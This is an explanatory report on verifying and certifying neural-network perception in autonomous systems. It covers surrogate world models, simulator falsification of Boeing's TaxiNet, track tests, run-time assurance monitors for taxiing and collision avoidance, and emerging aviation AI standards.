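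Most of the trouble came from rounding the car's possible positions out to whole cells. At 0.3 meters per second, the car moves 1.5 centimeters in a control step of 0.05 seconds. Each cell is 60 centimeters wide, but a car at the edge of one cell can enter the next, so the analysis counts the whole next cell as reachable. After another step it adds the cell after that, and soon the analysis has the car hitting the obstacle. When it analyzed one step at a time, the method could not prove any cell safe, even at long distances and very low speeds. Analyzing three steps together produced the 2,669 proofs.

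In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett decided every remaining cell. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in the other 3,464. The computation took 1,043 hours on graphics processors, about 1,030 of them for the cells that Cai and colleagues had left open. The most productive step, backward analysis, settled 3,774 cells. It starts from the collision and computes which earlier states could lead to it. If none of the car's possible states at some moment is among them, the car is safe.

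Most of the crashes are unavoidable. Under the benchmark's equations, full braking slows the car by 7.93 meters per second every second, so it needs about 57 meters to stop from top speed. In just under a third of the grid, no controller could prevent a collision.

This complete result relies on a weak surrogate. Akinwande and colleagues used the generator that Cai and colleagues released, and found that it reproduces the average brightness of the scene but loses its structure. It scores 0.449 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Its four latent variables have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which weather or lighting the 6,536 proofs cover.

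For a color version of the problem, the team built a better surrogate, a world model, which is a network trained to generate what a system would observe. It scores 0.823. Its only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions, at least within the simulator. The team decided over 80 percent of the cells in 550 hours, and nearly all of the rest were still unanalyzed. The team estimated that the whole grid would take about 3,600 hours.

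They also had to change the network under test. The released color benchmark estimates distance with an attention network, a type that is hard for verifiers to bound, so they replaced it with a convolutional one. In 10-hour trials, they proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the released size. The attention network was more accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 meters, compared with 0.38 for the convolutional one. For now, a developer who wants a proof may have to accept a less accurate network.

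### What has moved into the surrogate

Given a model of the camera, verification tools can now prove or disprove properties of a closed-loop system that takes images as input, which they could not do in 2018. The results so far are limited to systems with two state variables and small images. The color images in the braking example contain 3,072 numbers each, about a seventieth of the full TaxiNet input.

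For a proof about the surrogate to hold for the real vehicle, one more condition is sufficient:

{h(s, ξ) : ξ ∈ Ξ} ⊆ {g(s, z) : z ∈ Z}

Here h is the real camera, ξ stands for the actual conditions, g is the surrogate and z its latent variables. The surrogate must be able to generate every image that the camera can take in state s. Nobody could write down the set of those camera images, so the specification problem has become whether the surrogate covers them all, and no formal guarantee shows that it does.

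The new question is still easier to work on. The surrogate's images only have to produce a range of steering or braking commands that includes those from real images, even if the images themselves don't match. Engineers can test this on recorded pictures. But if 10,000 fresh images all pass, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 would fail under the same conditions. At one image per second, that still allows a failure about every 56 minutes. The proof covers every case in the surrogate's range, but only a statistical test connects the surrogate to the real camera.

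Akinwande and colleagues have not yet tried that test on a real camera. They trained and evaluated their world models on simulated images, and they list real camera data among their next steps.

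## Simulation tests, run-time monitors and the path to deployment

A flight simulator can run the full TaxiNet network together with its controller and the aircraft. The simulator generates the camera images, so engineers don't need to describe mathematically what a runway looks like. They can use this setup for falsification, an automated search for conditions under which a system violates its specification, but a search that finds no failures does not prove that there are none.

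### Four thousand simulated taxi runs

Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet in the X-Plane simulator with VerifAI, a falsification toolkit. They varied the aircraft's starting position across and along the runway, its heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. The aircraft could start up to 8 meters from the centerline and point up to 30 degrees away from it, so the team relaxed Boeing's requirement and gave the aircraft 10 seconds to come within 1.5 meters of the centerline. It then had to stay there until the 30-second run ended.

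VerifAI gives each run a score, ρ, that shows how narrowly it passed or failed. For Boeing's original requirement, the score amounts to

ρ = min over t of (1.5 − |CTE(t)|)

A run that strays 4 meters at its worst moment scores −2.5, and any negative score is a failure. A search algorithm can use falling scores to find failures, but random sampling was enough here. TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement in only 55.2 percent of about 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1 percent.

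The team then tested possible causes. Under clear skies, performance rose and fell through the afternoon as the aircraft's shadow moved across the image. The fluctuations disappeared when the team switched off shadows in the simulator. A proof of local robustness would not have covered a moving shadow. The aircraft veered off completely about 1,450 meters along the runway, where a second runway crosses it and interrupts the markings. TaxiNet also failed consistently in dim early-morning light. When the team replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading, the aircraft passed the tests it had failed, so the fault lay in the network, not the controller.

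Retraining helped a great deal. Each new version used as many training images as the original:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of all conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better than the two general ones at the intersection but worse on the rest of the runway. Adding known failures to an existing training set could even worsen performance. When the team trained the 82 percent version further with 20 percent more images, its score rose to 85 percent if the added images were general and fell to 73 percent if they showed the intersection. Fremont and colleagues wrote that a failure rate of 14 percent is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

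None of these percentages predicts how often the aircraft would fail in service, because they depend on the mix of conditions that the team chose, including starts far from the centerline. The team also trained and tested the new versions on the same simulated runway. Even 4,000 passes in 4,000 random runs would only show, at 95 percent confidence, that the aircraft fails no more than about once in 11 hours of taxiing under the same mix of conditions. A search aimed at failures doesn't directly give even this bound, because its runs are not a random sample.

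Falsification also cannot find a failure whose cause the simulator does not reproduce. X-Plane seemed to draw rain only when the setting reached about 25 percent, so the team could not test light rain. They had to write their own add-on to put a tire mark on the runway, and they removed it after finding that it made almost no difference.

### How often a test track agreed with the simulator

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests with a real car. Assured Autonomy helped fund the work, along with the National Science Foundation, Toyota and others. The team built a detailed digital copy of a test site in Concord, California, and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian hesitates in the middle of the crossing. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system from Baidu. A run counted as unsafe if the center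 of the car came within 2.5 meters of the pedestrian.

About 2 percent of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team chose seven cases, two unsafe and five safe, and ran them 23 times on the track with a pedestrian dummy. The track agreed with the simulator in 19 of the 23 runs:

- Of 8 runs of the unsafe cases, 5 were unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy.
- Of 15 runs of the safe cases, 14 were safe on the track.

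The simulator was therefore useful for choosing track tests. An arbitrary selection would probably have contained few dangerous cases, and track tests take a lot of labor. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs.

The agreement on safe cases is weaker evidence than it looks. If the 15 runs were independent, one unsafe result would still be compatible with a true unsafe rate as high as 28 percent. In the run that did not match simulation, the car came within 1.94 meters of the dummy, compared with 5.85 meters in simulation. Repeats of a single test also varied, with minimum distances from about 3 to 14 meters.

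A guarantee can carry over from a simulator to reality if engineers bound the largest gap between simulated and real paths, in both position and timing. Fremont and colleagues measured gaps of roughly 5 to 11 meters or seconds and concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough for guarantees. The gaps were this large even after the team reran the simulations with the pedestrian's timing and walking distance recorded on the track.

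A proof about perception would also leave out the causes of most of the unsafe track runs. The team attributed the collision to the car's failure to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. They traced four of the other five unsafe runs to planning, as the car alternated between yielding and trying to pass, and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk.

### Monitors for a taxiing aircraft

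If neither proof nor testing can show that a network is safe, engineers can limit the damage it can do. In run-time assurance, monitors watch an untrusted component and switch to a trusted backup when safety is threatened. Cofer, who led the Collins team, built such a system around Boeing's taxiing network, following a 2017 standard for unmanned aircraft, ASTM F3269-17. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline without using the neural network:

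- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time.
- The computer vision monitor looks for the centerline with conventional edge and pattern detection.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations and takes over when the other two are unavailable.

A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence. A second program, the contingency manager, then tells the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt, depending on its position and where it would stop if it braked. The team generated both programs from formal specifications and with a proof of correctness. They thus applied formal verification to the much simpler logic around the network instead of the network itself. A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, which helps the aircraft resume normal taxiing after a false alarm or a temporary problem.

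The slow command avoids unnecessary stops on the runway. Suppose the brakes slow the aircraft by 2 meters per second every second, and it is 0.6 meters from the centerline with a heading error of 10 degrees. At 5 meters per second, it needs 6.25 meters to stop and drifts another 1.1 meters sideways, which takes it past Boeing's limit of 1.5 meters. At 2.5 meters per second, it needs 1.6 meters to stop, drifts less than 0.3 meters, and stays within the limit.

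To demonstrate the system, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One network, trained only on morning images, had to taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to taxi it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gave no failure rates, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliably.

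### Are the monitors easier to verify than the network?

In 2020, Cofer listed a potential problem with this approach, which is that engineers may not be able to define monitors and a backup that are simpler to verify than the learned component. For taxiing, the backup is clearly simpler to verify because the aircraft can just stop. The selector and contingency manager are also simpler because they handle a few numbers and three commands.

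The position estimates are more difficult. An inertial monitor adds up accelerations twice, so a constant measurement error b produces a position error of

e(t) = ½ b t²

An acceleration error of only 0.01 meters per second squared makes the inertial monitor's estimate wrong by 1.5 meters after about 17 seconds. The GPS monitor drifts more slowly, but a steady velocity error of 0.05 meters per second makes its estimate equally wrong after 30 seconds. Cofer's design corrects the GPS estimate with the computer vision monitor and starts the inertial monitor from whichever of the other two is better. Over a long taxi, all three monitors may therefore depend on a camera.

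Engineers can trace every line of the vision monitor's code to a requirement, which is impossible for a neural network. But they still have to show that the monitor finds the centerline in shadow, in poor light and at runway intersections. This is the same specification problem that makes the network hard to verify. The proof of the selector does not solve it, because the proof covers how the selector responds to the estimates, not whether they are right.

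A monitor can be much simpler when reliable measurements are available. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, and NASA credits it with saving 10 pilots. This is run-time assurance in regular service, but it did not come from DARPA's program and contains no machine learning, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). The same paper describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced control systems until engineers can prove the properties of neural controllers.

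### Collision avoidance in flight

An aircraft in the air cannot stop, so the Collins and Boeing teams needed a different backup for their later work on collision avoidance. Cofer presented the design in 2023. When another aircraft comes too close, a neural network and a conventional planner each propose a route. The run-time assurance software predicts the intruder's path and its own aircraft's path on each route, checks the separation, and chooses a route.

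The monitor receives the intruder's position as numbers that the intruder broadcasts by radio. It can therefore use geometry instead of interpreting images, which makes it far easier to verify than a vision monitor. But it needs the intruder to broadcast its position, and it still has to predict what the intruder will do. The program's stated goal was to keep aircraft apart "given assumptions about traffic behavior". The backup is also more complicated than a brake, and the software can choose only between the plans it receives.

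The network flew with run-time assurance in a test with two aircraft, one of which acted as the intruder. Cofer also showed a moving weather cell, an intentionally defective network, and replanning to look further ahead. He did not state which of these cases were flown or simulated, so they do not count as flight evidence. The defective network matters most for judging the monitor, because a network that behaves well does not require the monitor to intervene. The analysis with Marabou found that even the normal network could fail to turn away at the minimum distance, which is a good reason to keep monitoring it.

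### What certification could accept

In 2020 Cofer wrote that engineers could not rely on structural coverage or on formal methods "(yet)" to rule out unintended behavior in learned components. *Panel Summaries and Notes* (Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues, 2019) reports that a 2019 workshop panel had similarly concluded that verifying an autonomous system might prove impossible, in which case run-time assurance might be needed. Cofer was on the panel, so this is not independent confirmation.

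By 2023 Cofer saw two ways to begin. Aviation software has assurance levels based on how serious a failure would be, with level A the strictest. At level D, where a failure has only minor effects, developers could treat a network as a black box and test it against its requirements. He thought networks could reach even level A if they were small or had a simple operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. He had in mind a few numeric inputs with fixed limits and explicitly excluded images.

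The restriction makes sense because engineers have several ways to rule out surprises in small networks. Cofer listed formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning and extremely dense testing. Testing five inputs at 100 values each means 10 billion combinations, which a computer could finish in under three hours at a million per second. The reduced taxiing network has roughly 10³⁰⁸ possible input pictures, which is too many to test this way.

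Cofer noted that machine learning isn't necessary for simple applications, where developers use it to save memory or computing time. Neural networks are most useful for perception, where he expected the highest levels of assurance to remain a challenge.

Collins also worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on a project that proposed using formal methods to meet some certification objectives. The project, which finished in 2023, tested stability, robustness and other properties of a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts. This work is a more direct step toward certification than the taxiing proofs, although its network takes numbers rather than images as input.

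The industry standard is still unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards organizations, set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in aviation in 2019. Its main document, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025. At that time the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the document as a draft, with a new target publication date of December 31, 2026.

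A companion document on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) is planned for June 2027. Boeing trained its collision-avoidance network this way, so the main standard alone may not settle how to certify such a network.

EASA has published guidance in a concept paper, now in its second issue, and has a rulemaking task on AI. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a research project supporting both examined whether training data are representative, how well a network's performance carries over to new inputs, and how robust networks are. The draft standard's process, as Cofer described it in 2023, includes the same three questions. A developer would have to answer them for the whole operational design domain, so a proof about one image or one surrogate would supply only part of the evidence.

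### Views from outside the program

Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, credit the program with advancing formal methods and run-time monitoring. But they argue that the remaining gaps will stay unclear unless researchers work out how such methods fit into systems engineering, the process that takes a system from requirements through testing to maintenance.

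Ellis and colleagues sorted published techniques into three stages: development, acquisition and sustainment. Most of the research they found was about development, with less to help a buyer evaluate a finished system or an operator keep it safe. They judged this by counting the references in each part of their own short survey, which is a rough measure. The gap matters for a defense program because a military buyer has to decide which evidence to demand before accepting a vehicle, and Ellis and colleagues found no framework for comparing how thorough and effective the new techniques are.

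The Computing Community Consortium, which brings together American computer scientists, held workshops on the wider field in 2019 and 2020. In the resulting report, *Assured Autonomy: Path Toward Living With Autonomous Systems We Can Trust*, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues wrote that engineers might formally verify a vehicle's control module, but that verification of neural perception "would necessarily be statistical". The 2026 emergency-braking proofs show that this claim was too strong for a system with a simulated camera, but it still holds for a system with a real one.

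Topcu and colleagues also described certification of autonomous systems as in its infancy at best. They saw a circular problem in which wide deployment requires assurance that can only be completed through wide deployment. They suggested that certifiers and regulators could help break the circle by taking calculated risks. For systems that learn and adapt in operation, they recommended verifying a design provisionally and continually rechecking its assumptions, which is close to DARPA's idea of continual assurance. They were not reviewing DARPA's program, so their agreement supports its direction but not its results.

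Developers' habits are a further obstacle. Mitra (2021) argued in *Towards Continuous Assurance for Autonomy Software* that verification tools have to work with the code and interfaces developers already use, and called new languages and formalisms "non-starters". He cited Amazon, where engineers wrote specifications in the same language as their code. This somewhat limited what they could express, but the benefits were greater. The Collins demonstration, by contrast, required its users to work with a separate language for the system's architecture, a tool for checking contracts between components and another for the assurance case.

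### What came after the program

Boeing (2025) tested automatic taxiing with a Cessna Caravan at a NASA facility in California. The system steers using digital taxi instructions and sensors while pilots constantly monitor it. The task resembles TaxiNet's, but Boeing credited its Product Development team and did not mention DARPA, TaxiNet or neural networks. There is therefore no good reason to attribute the tests to Assured Autonomy, although a connection is possible.

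In June 2022, DARPA asked for proposals for Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), a program that combines neural networks with explicit rules and logical reasoning. DARPA (2022) said that high levels of autonomy remained hard to achieve despite better assurance technology. Machine learning lacked transparency and robustness, while systems built on symbolic reasoning could be assured but coped badly with real-world uncertainty. Assured Autonomy had mostly added proofs and monitors to neural networks, whereas ANSR aims to redesign the component itself to make it easier to assure.

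Cofer described Collins's ANSR project as including older methods that the company had worked on under Assured Autonomy: contracts between components, verification at design time and in operation, and dynamic assurance cases. Adding symbolic reasoning also does not remove the specification problem. When DARPA announced the ANSR teams, program manager Alvaro Velasquez defined trust as confidence in a system's ability to perform "an underspecified task" (DARPA, *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions*, 2023).
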